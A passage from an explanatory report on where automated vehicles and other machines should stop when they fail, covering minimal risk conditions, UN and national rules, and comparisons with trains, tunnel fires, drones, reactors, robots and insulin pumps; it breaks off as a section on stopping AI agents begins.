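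The attainable condition is the best state the car can reach, given the limits of its driving system, the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. The expected condition is the state it should reach given the limits of the vehicle and the surroundings, but leaving out those of the driving system. Let $S$ be all the stopping places that a fully working driving system could reach, and $S'$ those that the actual system can reach. Then $S'$ is part of $S$, and

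$$\min_{x\in S'}R(x)\ \ge\ \min_{x\in S}R(x)$$

where $R(x)$ is the risk of reaching place $x$ and standing there. The left side is the risk of the attainable condition and the right side that of the expected one. Any difference between them is due to the driving system.

Smith gives three examples:

- A driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic and the car physically can't reach the shoulder. Stopping in the lane is both the attainable and the expected condition.
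- A blizzard or a crash suddenly blocks a narrow road for every vehicle. Here too, stopping in the lane is both.
- The car hits a deer and loses critical sensors, so it cannot detect whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane is the attainable condition, but the expected one is stopping on the shoulder. The driving system has failed, even if it did the best it could.

A human driver blinded in the collision with the deer might also stop in the lane. Smith answers that engineers can give a car spare sensors and backup power, but nobody can redesign a human. He still wants to call such cases failures, though he accepts that they are inevitable and sometimes tolerable.

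Smith's main argument concerns SAE International's levels of automation. At level 3 the system drives, but a person has to take over when prompted. At level 4 the system has to reach a minimal risk condition without help. If that condition were defined as whatever the system can manage, any system that reliably stops, even if only in its lane, would qualify as level 4, and level 3 would disappear. Smith avoids this circularity by requiring the car to stop outside the traffic lanes unless the vehicle or the surroundings prevent it. The person has to achieve this at level 3, and the system at level 4.

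Smith concedes that the line between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle is hard to draw. A brake actuator might belong to either, especially in a vehicle designed from the start to drive itself. But SAE International's definitions already depend on a similar line, because they treat a failure mitigation strategy as a function of the vehicle rather than of its driving system.

The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium argued for a more flexible definition, in which stopping in the path "must be considered" a valid minimal risk condition in some situations, such as a broken axle, a flooded road, a sudden whiteout or a crash that leaves the car unable to move. Smith would probably accept most of these, because the vehicle or the surroundings prevent anything better.

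Smith and the consortium disagree about other cases on the consortium's list. One is a large-scale conflict between sensors, which the consortium accepts as a reason to stop in the path. Smith would call that stop attainable but not expected. In another, slow traffic keeps the car from reaching the roadside before its reserve power runs out. Smith says that an inadequate backup power supply does not lower the requirements for the expected condition. The consortium could reply that every battery has a limit and that no design can guarantee a way through every traffic jam.

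A flexible definition also avoids a bad incentive. A company that has to record every stop in a lane as a failure might program its cars to attempt more lane changes, including ones like the 5% case in the table. But always counting a stop in the lane as a success creates a bad incentive too, because adding spare sensors and larger batteries would not improve the company's record.

Smith's distinction is therefore more useful for judging a design than for controlling a car. Smith agrees that a car with damaged sensors should take the safest option it still has, whatever that option is called. Evaluators could use his terms to count how often a fleet needs that option because of its own limitations.

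They would also apply to stops that don't count as fallback under some standards. ISO counts a temporary stop within the operational design domain as part of normal driving. That would probably include a robotaxi waiting for a remote assistant at a dark traffic light in San Francisco. If so, ISO's requirements for minimal risk manoeuvres would not apply to most of the stoppages there. Smith argued after the blackout that a vehicle that pauses in a live lane when a human driver would not is arguably level 3.

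### What the new UN rules require

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two sets of rules for automated driving in June 2026. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for countries in a separate agreement, including the United States. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, the rules were expected to enter into force in about a month, but under the UN's treaty notice, Regulation 185 cannot do so before late January 2027.

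The global regulation does not bind US companies by itself. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of it, and a country that finds it cannot do so tells the World Forum why.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), both sets of rules depend more on a manufacturer's safety management, its documented case that the vehicle is safe, and monitoring after sale than on tests with fixed pass marks. This approach can cover situations that nobody thought to test. It also leaves many decisions about where the vehicle may stop to the manufacturer and the authority that assesses it.

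The rules state when a car must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or where it ends up. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed official guidance, under which the car is expected to be fully stopped with its parking brake on, and perhaps with its hazard lights flashing. It might be in its lane, on the shoulder, off the motorway or in the nearest parking space, depending on the situation and on what the system can do. Because the system's capability is taken into account, this is close to Smith's attainable condition, and a stop in a live lane can count even when a better-equipped car would have reached the shoulder.

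In April 2026, experts in the drafting group recommended leaving out the explanation of fallback because the group had not fully explored how it would differ between two classes of automated driving feature. In a September paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the UK still listed as open questions how to define the condition, how to assess its risk and what duties follow it. The guidance went to the World Forum in November 2026.

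The global regulation's braking threshold of 4 m/s² is no longer bracketed as provisional, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The threshold is in an annex table that also refers to fallback. The same number appears in UN Regulation 157, which UNECE, the UN commission responsible for these rules, describes as its first regulatory step for automated driving systems.

Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while the driver does something else. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car switches on its hazard lights and slows down, with a target deceleration of no more than 4 m/s². The original version of the regulation kept the car in its lane while it did this, and a later version also allows lane changes. Once the car has stopped, it may not move away until somebody operates it manually.

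A deceleration of 4 m/s² is gentle enough for the follower in the earlier two-car example, who could cope with up to 6 m/s². It is slightly too hard for the lorry 25 metres behind, whose limit was 3.8 m/s². A fixed cap on deceleration therefore prevents the worst stops but still allows some that are too hard for the vehicle behind.

### Disruption, instructions and reports

Regulation 185 also prohibits unreasonable disruption of traffic. The UK's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed wording to make clear that this does not forbid normal interaction, such as joining from a slip road, slowing for traffic lights or waiting to turn across oncoming traffic. The clarification is sensible, because a car could hardly drive in a city without ever making other drivers slow down. But none of the examples helps to decide when a stationary car becomes an unreasonable disruption, which might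 depend on where it stops, since two minutes at a junction could be normal in a traffic jam but unreasonable in front of a fire station.

Another UK proposal deals more directly with blocked emergency vehicles. An automated vehicle must have a strategy for detecting and responding to instructions from police and similar officials, including orders to move out of the way or avoid a particular road. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the manufacturer may rely on remote intervention or let the official drive the car. The proposal's examples include lights, sirens, audio messages and written signs, but not the hand signals that San Francisco's firefighters use first.

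The reporting rules may not cover bad stopping places. The draft required no report when a car reached a mitigated risk condition in an unsafe place, and it did not define an unsafe place. SAE International proposed revised guidance on such reports in April for this reason, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Autoware has a similar gap, since it reports success once the car has stopped. If the cars in Wuhan stopped as designed, a count of failures to reach a mitigated risk condition would be zero for that evening.

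Reports would be more useful if they included the location of each stop, how long it lasted and how close other vehicles came. Research that the European Commission presented to the drafting group in October suggests that closeness is worth measuring. In US driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Time to collision scored 0.832. GlobalAutoRegs lists the research among proposals for monitoring cars in service. Companies could record both measures for vehicles that approach a stopped robotaxi.

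### National rules on blocked roads

California's rules require companies to respond faster than the UN's do. From July 2026, Assembly Bill 1777 requires a company to provide a telephone line for emergency services and a two-way voice link in each car. When officials send an electronic message closing an area, the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. Police can also issue the company a notice of noncompliance when one of its cars breaks a traffic law.

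The electronic message is a clear improvement on 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on calls to Waymo about one emergency. But the two-minute limit applies only to the company's instruction to its cars, and a car that is waiting for an assistant or stuck behind another car may not be able to obey it. The law therefore works best if officials close the area before cars start to stop there.

At the federal level, NHTSA opened a consultation on 31 July 2026 about updating its guidance for automated driving. Possible topics include emergency responders, remote assistance and what a vehicle does after a crash. Comments are due by July 2027, and the guidance will be voluntary, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

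China had drafted a national regulation before the Wuhan outage. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative told a UN working group in January 2026 that the draft was based on the draft global regulation, with additional and more detailed provisions. After the outage, Chinese-language media reported that the authorities had stopped issuing new licences for automated driving. Such a pause limits how many cars can fail at once, but it doesn't change where existing cars stop.

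The US rules for stopped lorries are sensible but depend on a driver being present. The driver of a commercial lorry that stops on a road or its shoulder has to put out warning devices, usually reflective triangles, within ten minutes, and a driverless lorry has nobody to do this. On a divided highway, the devices go about 3, 30 and 60 metres behind the lorry.

Waymo and the driverless lorry company Aurora asked in 2023 to use flashing beacons on the cab instead. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration refused in December 2024 because it saw too little evidence that the beacons would be equally safe, but it gave Aurora a temporary waiver in October 2025.

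A beacon starts working immediately, whereas triangles may not be out for the first ten minutes. In that time, a lorry without them would have a 1% chance of being hit at the strike rate in the earlier lane example. But a beacon is only as far back as the lorry. If the lorry is just beyond the crest of a hill, a triangle 60 metres behind it gives a driver at 108 km/h two more seconds to react. A driverless lorry could get some of the same benefit by stopping where drivers behind can see it from far away, which a rule about equipment does not require.

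Japan has proposed a lamp that would identify vehicles under automated control. GlobalAutoRegs reports that about 70% of people surveyed in four countries wanted some way to tell such vehicles apart. The lamp would shine steadily, so it would be a poor warning that the vehicle was stationary, but hazard lights already give that warning.

### Refuges and quicker lane closures

A refuge gives a car somewhere to stop on a road without a shoulder, but the car has to reach it. If refuges are 1.6 km apart and the car can still drive at 60 km/h, it needs 48 seconds on average to get to the next one, and up to 96 seconds. Its sensors, steering and backup power have to keep working for that long. A car designed to stop within ten seconds of a power failure would usually stop before it reached a refuge.

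England's smart motorways provide some evidence about what happens without a shoulder. On some of them, the hard shoulder has become a permanent traffic lane, and drivers in trouble are meant to reach an emergency area. In a 2020 review, the UK Department for Transport found that moving vehicles were more likely to hit stopped ones on these roads than on conventional motorways, but less likely to hit each other. The government later paid for more than 150 additional emergency areas.

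This comparison supports ranking a shoulder above a live lane. It is weaker evidence about automated vehicles, because human drivers and automated systems decide differently whether to keep going, and a driverless car may lose its sensors while its engine still works. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the refuges from other differences between the roads.

Road operators can also reduce the danger to a car that is already standing in a lane by closing the lane. In the example with one strike per 1,000 minutes, suppose they close it after five minutes and this makes strikes ten times less likely. The risk over 30 minutes falls from about 3% to

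$$5\times 0.001+25\times 0.0001=0.75\%$$

This is nearly as low as the 0.7% for moving to the shoulder, and closing the lane after one minute would reduce the risk further, to about 0.4%. An automated car could report its position as soon as it begins to stop, without waiting for a camera operator or another driver to notice it. Reporting its position takes no extra driving ability, so it would help even a car that has lost all its sensors, as long as its radio works.

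Neither refuges nor lane closures can handle a large fleet-wide stop. A refuge with room for three or four cars is little use if thirty stop on the same stretch of road, and closing a lane for each of them might close the whole road.

### Remote driving where a stop is tolerable

A remote driver could steer a disabled car out of the way, as long as the connection lasts. If it fails, the car has to stop by itself, possibly in a worse place than before. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* therefore links where remote driving is suitable with the vehicle's ability to make a minimal risk manoeuvre there.

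Suppose a remotely driven vehicle stops whenever its connection fails, which happens once every 2,000 km. If 3% of these stops lead to a collision, remote driving adds about one collision every 67,000 km. On roads where only 0.1% of stops lead to a collision, it adds one every 2 million km. Choosing safer roads for stopping can therefore prevent as many of these collisions as making the connection thirty times more reliable.

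Designers have to consider where a vehicle will stop as well as how hard it brakes. Gentler braking prevented many rear-end collisions in Brettin and colleagues' simulations, but a car braking at 1.71 m/s² needs 56 metres to stop from 50 km/h, and nobody is driving it remotely while it brakes. From 30 km/h it needs only 20 metres, so a low speed limit for remote driving allows a gentle stop without a long clear road ahead.

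The EU currently prohibits remote driving for the fully automated vehicles it approves, so a failed connection cannot leave a car without its driver. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), a remote operator may confirm a manoeuvre that the car proposes or request a minimal risk manoeuvre, but the car keeps driving itself. This also means that nobody can drive the car to safety remotely if its own driving software fails.

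In October 2026 the UK proposed that the UN drafting group distinguish remote driving from remote assistance, fleet management and remote termination, in which someone disables an automated feature from a distance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it also suggested considering new requirements for what a car does when expected remote support doesn't arrive. Such a requirement would have applied to the queue in San Francisco. It could, for example, require a car to leave the junction within a set time if nobody answers.

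### Criteria for moving off again

A stopped car may need to move before anyone repairs it. The European Commission allows an on-board or remote operator to request a manoeuvre at up to 6 km/h to a better place nearby, using whatever capability the car has left. This is a useful compromise between leaving a damaged car in a live lane and letting it rejoin traffic.

Even this short move can be dangerous on a fast road. At 6 km/h, a car takes nine seconds to travel the 15 metres it might need to reach the shoulder, and in that time a vehicle approaching at 90 km/h covers 225 metres. The stopped car therefore needs either a very large gap, confirmed by working rear sensors, or a closed lane.

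Rejoining traffic takes more room. A car that accelerates from rest at $a$ to match traffic at speed $v$ loses $v^2/2a$ metres to a vehicle approaching at that speed. At 25 m/s and 2 m/s², this is 156 metres. Adding a following distance of 1.5 seconds makes the required gap about 194 metres. If a fault limits the acceleration to 1 m/s², the gap grows to 350 metres. A car whose rear sensors reach only 100 metres should not rejoin this traffic without help, even if it has repaired the fault that made it stop.

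Designs also differ on whether a stopped vehicle can resume normal driving automatically. The ISO standard rules this out. In Autoware, the vehicle returns to normal operation once the problem has gone, although a company can require a person's approval first. Automatic recovery would clear the road sooner after a brief sensor fault. Human approval gives someone a chance to notice a problem the software missed, but if a hundred cars stop together, it can create the same kind of queue as in San Francisco.

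A sensible rule would depend on what caused the stop. If a car loses its connection for ten seconds but its own systems still work, it could move off by itself after checking its surroundings and confirming that it can stop again. After a collision, it should wait for a person who can check whether anyone is underneath. Neither the Cruise software nor an assistant looking through forward cameras could reliably check that.

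## Trains, aircraft, reactors and factory machines

Factory machines and trains have had emergency stops for more than a century, whereas no aircraft has one that works in flight. Five questions explain most of the differences between machines:

1. Does stopping remove the hazard?
2. Does the stopped state last without power?
3. Does anyone depend on what the machine does?
4. Is anything else moving nearby?
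5. Can many units stop together?

Once a car has stopped in a motorway lane, its own speed is no longer a danger, and it needs no power to stay still. Its problems come from the traffic around it and from faults that stop many cars at once. Trains, aircraft, reactors and factory machines have different problems.

### Factory machines

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three kinds of stop. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* gives the definitions. The examples here are illustrative.

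| Category | What happens to the power | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It goes off immediately | A conveyor motor coasts to rest |
| 1 | It stays on until the machine has stopped, then goes off | A robot arm brakes under control before its motors lose power |
| 2 | It stays on | A machine tool pauses and holds its position |

A category 0 stop, which cuts the power, relies on the least equipment working, so it suits a machine whose controller or motor drive may be faulty. But cutting the power doesn't necessarily stop the machine. *Stop Categories* quotes a note in the standard that removing power doesn't imply any particular state of mechanical or hydraulic brakes.

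If a robot is holding a heavy part on a vertical axis and its brake takes 0.2 seconds to grip after the power goes off, the part in free fall drops 20 cm and reaches 2 m/s before the brake starts to slow it. Cutting the power may also release a part held by an electromagnet or a vacuum cup. An arm swinging at 2 m/s that releases a part 1.5 metres above the floor throws it about 1.1 metres. A heavy saw blade or flywheel may keep spinning for minutes without power to brake it.

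A category 1 stop avoids these problems by slowing the machine with its motors and giving the brakes time to grip. But it relies on equipment that may have caused the emergency. Designers can add a timer that cuts the power after, say, one second, whether or not the machine has stopped.

Under ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, designers can choose a category 0 or category 1 stop, depending on the machine's risks. The *Product manual* for ABB's IRC5 robot controller allows either. Category 2 is unsuitable for an emergency stop because it leaves the motors powered, so a control fault could start the machine moving again.

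Stopping all movement can also be wrong. If two rollers have pulled in someone's hand, stopping them leaves the hand trapped. In a now-withdrawn edition of its emergency stop standard, ISO (2006) accepted that an emergency stop function may include reversing a movement, limiting it or putting a shield in the way.

The EU's Machinery Directive of 2006 requires that no moving part of a machine, and no piece the machine is holding, fall or fly out when the power supply fails. Manufacturers often meet this requirement with brakes that a spring closes and electricity holds open, or with grippers that need power to let go.

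In factories, the emergency stop is also a backup to the main protection, usually guards and fences that keep people away, according to the Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems*. A driverless car has no fence, so it has to rely on braking much more often than a factory machine relies on its emergency stop.

### Why trains brake when something fails

In a conventional air brake, compressed air in a pipe along the train holds the brakes off. If the pipe breaks or the train comes apart, the pressure falls and the brakes come on. The European brake standard summarised in iTeh Standards' *EN 14198:2026* (2026) requires automatic emergency braking when a train separates. In Britain, according to the *AWS & TPWS Handbook* (2015), the emergency brake also comes on if a driver does not respond to a signal warning.

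Braking is a good default for a train because it can't steer round obstacles, and because signals normally keep other trains out of the section of track it occupies, even when it stops unexpectedly. Railways need these signals because train drivers can't rely on sight to keep a safe distance, as motorists do. A passenger train braking at 1 m/s² needs almost a kilometre to stop from 160 km/h, which is often further than its driver can see.

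Protection against rear-end collisions sometimes fails. In December 1991 a train from Portsmouth ran into the back of a London–Cardiff express in the Severn Tunnel, as the Health and Safety Executive's *Railway Accident in the Severn Tunnel* (1994) reports. Hard braking can also cause an accident by itself. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Annual Report 2012* (2012) describes a freight train whose rear wagons pushed forward during emergency braking and forced a container wagon off the rails.

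A stopped train also needs something to keep it stopped. Air brakes can leak, so European rules require a parking brake that holds indefinitely without energy from the train. OTIF (2026), the intergovernmental organisation for international rail transport, explains that this requirement excludes brakes that depend on stored compressed air or electricity. At Lac-Mégantic in Canada in 2013, firefighters shut down the locomotive that was supplying air to a parked oil train. The air brakes slowly released, the handbrakes were too weak to hold the train, and it rolled into the town, where 47 people died.

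Passengers on a stopped train need power for longer than its brakes do. If the train relies on battery-powered ventilation after a power failure, OTIF's guidance calls for at least 30 minutes of acceptable air, though windows that open can meet the requirement instead. A three-hour stop on a hot day may therefore become dangerous.

### Burning trains in tunnels

Stopping a train does not put out a fire on board, and in a tunnel the smoke has few ways out. On 6 November 1972, a dining car caught fire as a night train passed through Japan's 13.9 km Hokuriku Tunnel. The operating manual required an emergency stop, however long the tunnel, so the crew stopped 5.3 km in. The power failed before they could finish uncoupling the burning car. Thirty people died of carbon monoxide poisoning and 714 were injured, according to Nakao's *Train Fire in Hokuriku Tunnel*. Japanese National Railways then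 changed the manual to require drivers to drive a burning train out of the tunnel.

The exit ahead was about 8.6 km away, and at 60 km/h the train could have reached it in just under nine minutes. European rules now require trains built for long tunnels to be able to run for 15 minutes at 80 km/h, or 20 km, with a fire on board. These trains also have barriers that give passengers time to move away from the fire.

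The Channel Tunnel has a more detailed version of this rule for its lorry shuttles. Each track has two 800-metre firefighting stations, where a water mist can contain a fire. A burning shuttle should normally continue to the next station, or leave the tunnel if it has passed the last one. But if the coach carrying the lorry drivers is at the rear, the shuttle should stop as soon as practicable, presumably because smoke would blow back over them if it kept moving.

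A fire on 17 January 2015 tested these procedures. The French and British accident investigators, BEA-TT and RAIB, reconstructed it in their *Technical investigation report concerning the fire on Eurotunnel freight shuttle 7340* (2016). As the shuttle entered the tunnel at noon, electricity arced from the overhead line to a radio aerial on one of the lorries. The power failed and the driver made a controlled stop, as the rules required, then set off again after two minutes. A camera recorded smoke in the lorry's cab at 12:04, but nobody noticed, and the procedures did not require anyone to inspect the train.

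Alarms alerted the staff 23 minutes after the arc. There was still at least a minute and a half left in which the shuttle could have stopped at the second firefighting station. But the control centre first had to find out whether another train was following, and by then it was too late. The fire then caused a second power failure. The controllers concentrated on their fire procedures and did not try to restore the power. BEA-TT and RAIB think restoring it would very possibly have let the train leave the tunnel.

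The driver stopped about 16 km from the exit, beside a passage into the service tunnel. All 42 people on board had reached the service tunnel by 12:37, and none was injured. At 100 km/h, driving to the exit would have taken nearly ten minutes, about as long as the evacuation. For the people on board, stopping beside a good escape route worked roughly as well as continuing might have.

The outcome was less good for the tunnel. The second group of firefighters, from outside, took three and a half hours to prepare to fight the fire, and normal service did not resume for six days. BEA-TT and RAIB point out that the firefighting stations operate only after everyone has left the train, so they protect the tunnel and its equipment but not the passengers. A rule that sends a train on to one of these stations can therefore benefit the railway without making the people on board safer.

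The two fires support the view that the danger of stopping in a tunnel depends on how quickly people can reach clean air from the stopping place, which is a narrower rule than "never stop in a tunnel". The Hokuriku train had about 760 passengers and no separate evacuation tunnel, whereas the shuttle had 42 people and a clean-air tunnel next to it.

A rule to keep trains moving also needs a second rule for trains that have to stop. In Norway in 2011, a train lost power, stopped in front of a fire inside a snow tunnel and could not back out, according to Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Railway report 2012/05* (2012). Everyone got out, but the fire destroyed the train. That year in Hokkaido, an express that had derailed stopped in a 685-metre tunnel and filled with smoke. Mass Transit's *Sapporo* (2011) reports that the evacuation was delayed because staff first had to see the fire themselves.

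### Overriding the passenger alarm

BSI's *Railway applications. Passenger alarm system. System requirements for mainline rail* lets the driver keep moving or choose a safe place to stop after a passenger pulls the alarm handle, because an automatic stop could leave a burning train in a tunnel.

Pulling the handle sets off a light and a sound in the cab. If the driver acknowledges the alarm, the train carries on under the driver's control. If the driver does not respond within ten seconds, the brakes come on, according to OTIF. This protects passengers if the driver is ill, and at 100 km/h the train travels only about 280 metres during the delay.

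While the train is leaving a platform, however, the alarm stops it automatically, because someone may be caught in a door and help is nearby. OTIF allows several criteria for when departure ends, such as the train having travelled about 100 metres. The best response to someone pulling the handle can therefore change within seconds.

If the alarm's communication system has failed, pulling the handle applies the brakes directly, though the driver should still be able to override them. According to Railway News' *UIC 541-6*, a broken wire in the alarm circuit also counts as an alarm. Both faults make a stop more likely, but a driver who is able to act can keep the train from stopping in the wrong place.

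### Aircraft and drones

An aeroplane stays up only while air flows over its wings, so it cannot stop in flight while someone works out what is wrong. An airliner that loses all its engines at 10,000 metres can usually glide well over 100 km, which gives the pilots time. However, its equivalent of a minimal risk condition is being stationary on the ground, and getting there requires navigation, control and a place to land.

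Some aircraft can now land in an emergency without a pilot. Garmin's Autoland system chooses an airport, radios air traffic control and lands the aircraft. The aircraft can stop only after a long sequence of tasks, all of which have to work. In December 2025 the system landed a King Air near Denver after a loss of cabin pressure, in what Garmin described as its first use in a real emergency.

A small drone with several rotors can hover, but hovering drains its battery. PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, lets operators choose among four responses to a lost radio link between drone and operator.

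| Response | When it works well | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position | The link is likely to return soon | The battery runs out |
| Return to the launch site | The drone has enough energy and a clear route | It hits something on the way |
| Land where it is | The ground below is clear | It comes down on a road, water or a person |
| Terminate the flight | The drone might otherwise reach a crowded area | It falls, perhaps without a parachute |

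When a drone loses its link, it is often best for it to wait for the link to return and fly home if it doesn't, but it has to leave with enough battery for the flight back. Suppose a drone with 25 minutes of battery flies 6 km with the wind behind it, at 20 m/s over the ground, and then loses its link. It has used five minutes and needs ten more to return against the wind at 10 m/s. It can therefore wait at most ten minutes, and a sensible operator would allow less, to keep a reserve.

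Terminating the flight is like a category 0 stop on a factory machine. It needs little more than a way to cut the power, so it may work when nothing else does. But a 2 kg drone falling from 100 metres could hit the ground at up to 44 m/s, ignoring air resistance. A parachute that slows it to 5 m/s would reduce the impact energy by about 99%. Without a parachute, terminating the flight makes sense if the drone is over empty ground and about to leave it, but is hard to justify over a crowd.

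The fallback for a lost link can also fail. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, lost its link during a test flight in Maryland. A software fault kept it from returning to its airfield as it should have, and it flew about 23 miles into restricted airspace around Washington before operators regained control. Air traffic controllers can keep other aircraft clear of a drone only if it does what they expect, so predictability may matter more than the best response to each situation.

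Drones can also fail together. In July 2023, a light show in Melbourne lost more than 400 of its 500 drones, most of them in the water, when the wind became too strong for them. The water limited the harm, but the same failure over a packed street could have injured many people.

### Nuclear reactors

A nuclear reactor can stop its chain reaction within seconds by inserting control rods that absorb neutrons. In many designs, electromagnets hold the rods up, so they fall into the core if the power fails. Even after the chain reaction stops, the radioactive fragments left by earlier fissions keep decaying and producing heat.

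A standard approximation for this decay heat, as a share of the reactor's full power $P_0$, is

$$\frac{P(t)}{P_0}\approx 0.066\left[t^{-0.2}-(t+t_0)^{-0.2}\right]$$

where $t$ is the time since shutdown and $t_0$ is how long the reactor ran before it, both in seconds. The table applies the formula to a reactor that produced 3,000 MW of heat for a year.

| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Heat |
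|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.4% | 192 MW |
| 1 minute | 2.7% | 81 MW |
| 1 hour | 1.1% | 32 MW |
| 1 day | 0.5% | 14 MW |
| 1 week | 0.25% | 8 MW |
| 30 days | 0.14% | 4 MW |

The formula is only a rough fit, and engineers use more detailed calculations for safety work. By this estimate, a shutdown cuts the reactor's heat output by about 94% almost at once, but the rest falls so slowly that it can still melt the fuel. After a day, the remaining 14 MW is enough to boil away about 22 tonnes of water an hour.

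At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan on 11 March 2011, the three operating reactors shut down automatically when an earthquake struck. The earthquake also cut the plant's connection to the grid, and emergency diesel generators took over. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami flooded the generators and much of the electrical equipment. The shutdown had worked, but all three cores melted because cooling could not be sustained.

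Shutting down makes cooling harder in one respect, because the plant stops producing electricity for its own pumps and has to draw it from the grid or from backup generators. A grid failure can shut down many reactors and cut off their outside power at the same time. During the North American blackout of August 2003, nine US reactors shut down automatically. Their backup generators worked, and none had a serious accident.

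A reactor needs cooling for years after it shuts down. When the Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine lost all outside power in September 2025, its six reactors had produced no electricity since September 2022, but diesel generators still had to run the cooling pumps for about a month. By then the fuel produced far less heat than it had just after shutdown, so if the generators had failed, the operators would have had much more time to restore cooling than those at Fukushima had.

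A reactor that kept running without cooling would overheat much faster than one that had shut down, so the right default is still to stop the chain reaction and keep the cooling going. This makes the shutdown fail-safe and the cooling fail-operational. Some newer designs use gravity and natural circulation to make cooling easier to maintain. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 reactor to cool itself for 72 hours without outside power or any action by its operators.

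### Legged robots

A wheeled robot usually stays upright when its power is cut, but a legged robot may collapse. Boston Dynamics therefore gives Spot, its four-legged robot, two kinds of emergency stop. According to the company's developer documentation, one cuts motor power immediately, and the other makes the robot settle onto the ground first. The second resembles a category 1 stop, except that the robot has to change its posture as well as its speed.

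The result of stopping Spot depends on where the robot is, as with a car in a traffic lane. Sitting down works well on a flat floor, but on a staircase the robot may slide or tumble even if it sits down correctly. Boston Dynamics therefore warns people to keep off stairs that Spot is using.

A humanoid robot has even less time. If it stays rigid but stops balancing, a small initial lean $\theta_0$ grows roughly as

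$$\theta(t)=\theta_0\cosh\left(t\sqrt{g/l}\right)$$

where $g$ is gravity and $l$ is the height of the robot's centre of mass. With $l=0.9$ metres, a lean of 1° becomes 10° in 0.9 seconds. If the knees also lose power, the robot falls sooner. A person standing beside it has little time to move away, and someone who presses the stop button to protect that person could cause the injury.

Better options are to kneel or sit down under power, or to fall away from people if there is no time for that. Both need working joints, and the second also needs sensors that can locate people. ISO has been drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to keep their balance.

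### Life-support devices

Stopping a life-support device can be dangerous. A patient who cannot breathe without a ventilator may suffer brain damage within minutes if it stops. Stopping an insulin pump is less urgent, but the decision is more complicated because both too much and too little insulin can kill.

Many modern insulin pumps pause delivery when a sensor predicts that the patient's blood sugar will fall too low. Pausing is a good temporary response because more insulin would lower blood sugar further. But pump users normally have no long-acting insulin in their bodies, so if delivery does not resume, their blood sugar can rise to a dangerous level within hours.

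In 2024 a fault in the iPhone app for Tandem's t:slim X2 insulin pump caused some pumps to stop unexpectedly. The app kept crashing and restarting, and the repeated Bluetooth communication drained the pump's battery. The US Food and Drug Administration said that Tandem had received 224 reports of injuries and none of deaths by 15 April 2024. The injury rate can't be calculated from these reports, because they don't include pumps that ran down without injuring anyone. They show that a fault in an accessory can stop a device that patients depend on, and that one software version can affect many patients.

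An insulin pump warns its user when the battery is low, but the warning helps only if the user is awake and has a charger or insulin pen available. A medical device can therefore stop by default only if the patient has another supply and the alarm sounds early enough for someone to switch to it.

### When stopping is a poor default

| Machine | Does stopping remove the hazard? | Does the stopped state last without power? | Does anyone depend on the function? | Is anything else moving nearby? | Can many stop together? |
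|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory robot arm | Usually, unless it drops a load or traps someone | Yes, with suitable brakes and grippers | Rarely | Usually not inside a fence | Yes, along a production line |
| Train on an open line | Usually | The brakes hold, but the ventilation may not last | Passengers, for transport | Yes, but signals separate the trains | Yes, in a power failure |
| Burning train in a tunnel | No | No, because smoke control needs power | Passengers, for escape | Other trains may be in the tunnel | Yes, behind the burning train |
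| Drone in flight | No, it can still fall | No | Sometimes | Aircraft, and people below | Yes, with shared weather or software |
| Nuclear reactor | Mostly, but decay heat remains | Only while cooling continues | The grid, and the plant's own pumps | No | Yes, when the grid fails |
| Legged robot | Only after it has settled | Yes, once it is stable on the ground | Rarely | Often people | Yes, with shared software |
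| Insulin pump | It prevents an overdose but not a lack of insulin | No, the patient soon needs insulin again | Yes, for survival | No | Yes, with shared software |

Stopping is likely to be a poor default in any of three cases: the hazard continues after the machine stops moving, as a fire does; the machine needs power to stay safe, as a hovering drone does; or somebody depends on the machine and has no substitute, as the user of an insulin pump does. A reactor fits the first two cases but still has to shut down, because continuing to run would be worse, and it needs a second system to make the shutdown safe.

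People can often manage the dangers of nearby traffic and simultaneous stops from outside the machine. Signals protect a stopped train from the one behind, and a fence keeps people away from a robot arm. Without such protection, a stop that is harmless for one machine on its own can be dangerous on a busy road or when a hundred machines stop at once.

A stop is a reasonable default if the stopped state stays safe for longer than help takes to arrive. A standing humanoid robot that loses power stays safe for less than a second, and a hovering drone for minutes. A sealed train may have only half an hour of good air, and a person whose insulin pump stops has a few hours. If help takes longer, designers have to provide backup power, a safer place to stop or a way to keep going. A car stopped in a motorway lane could stay there for days without anything inside it becoming dangerous, but another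 vehicle could hit it within minutes.

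## Stopping as the default for AI agents and other software

Stopping a program can cause problems because people and other programs may rely on it to keep running. Stock exchanges have decades of experience with this problem, because many halt trading automatically when prices move too far. There is much less experience with stopping AI agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks such as booking flights or moving money.

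### Trading halts

A market-wide circuit breaker halts trading when a share index moves by a set percentage in one day, to give investors time to calm down. China introduced one at the start of 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move ended it for the day (BOFIT, Bank of Finland, *Weekly Review 1/2016*).

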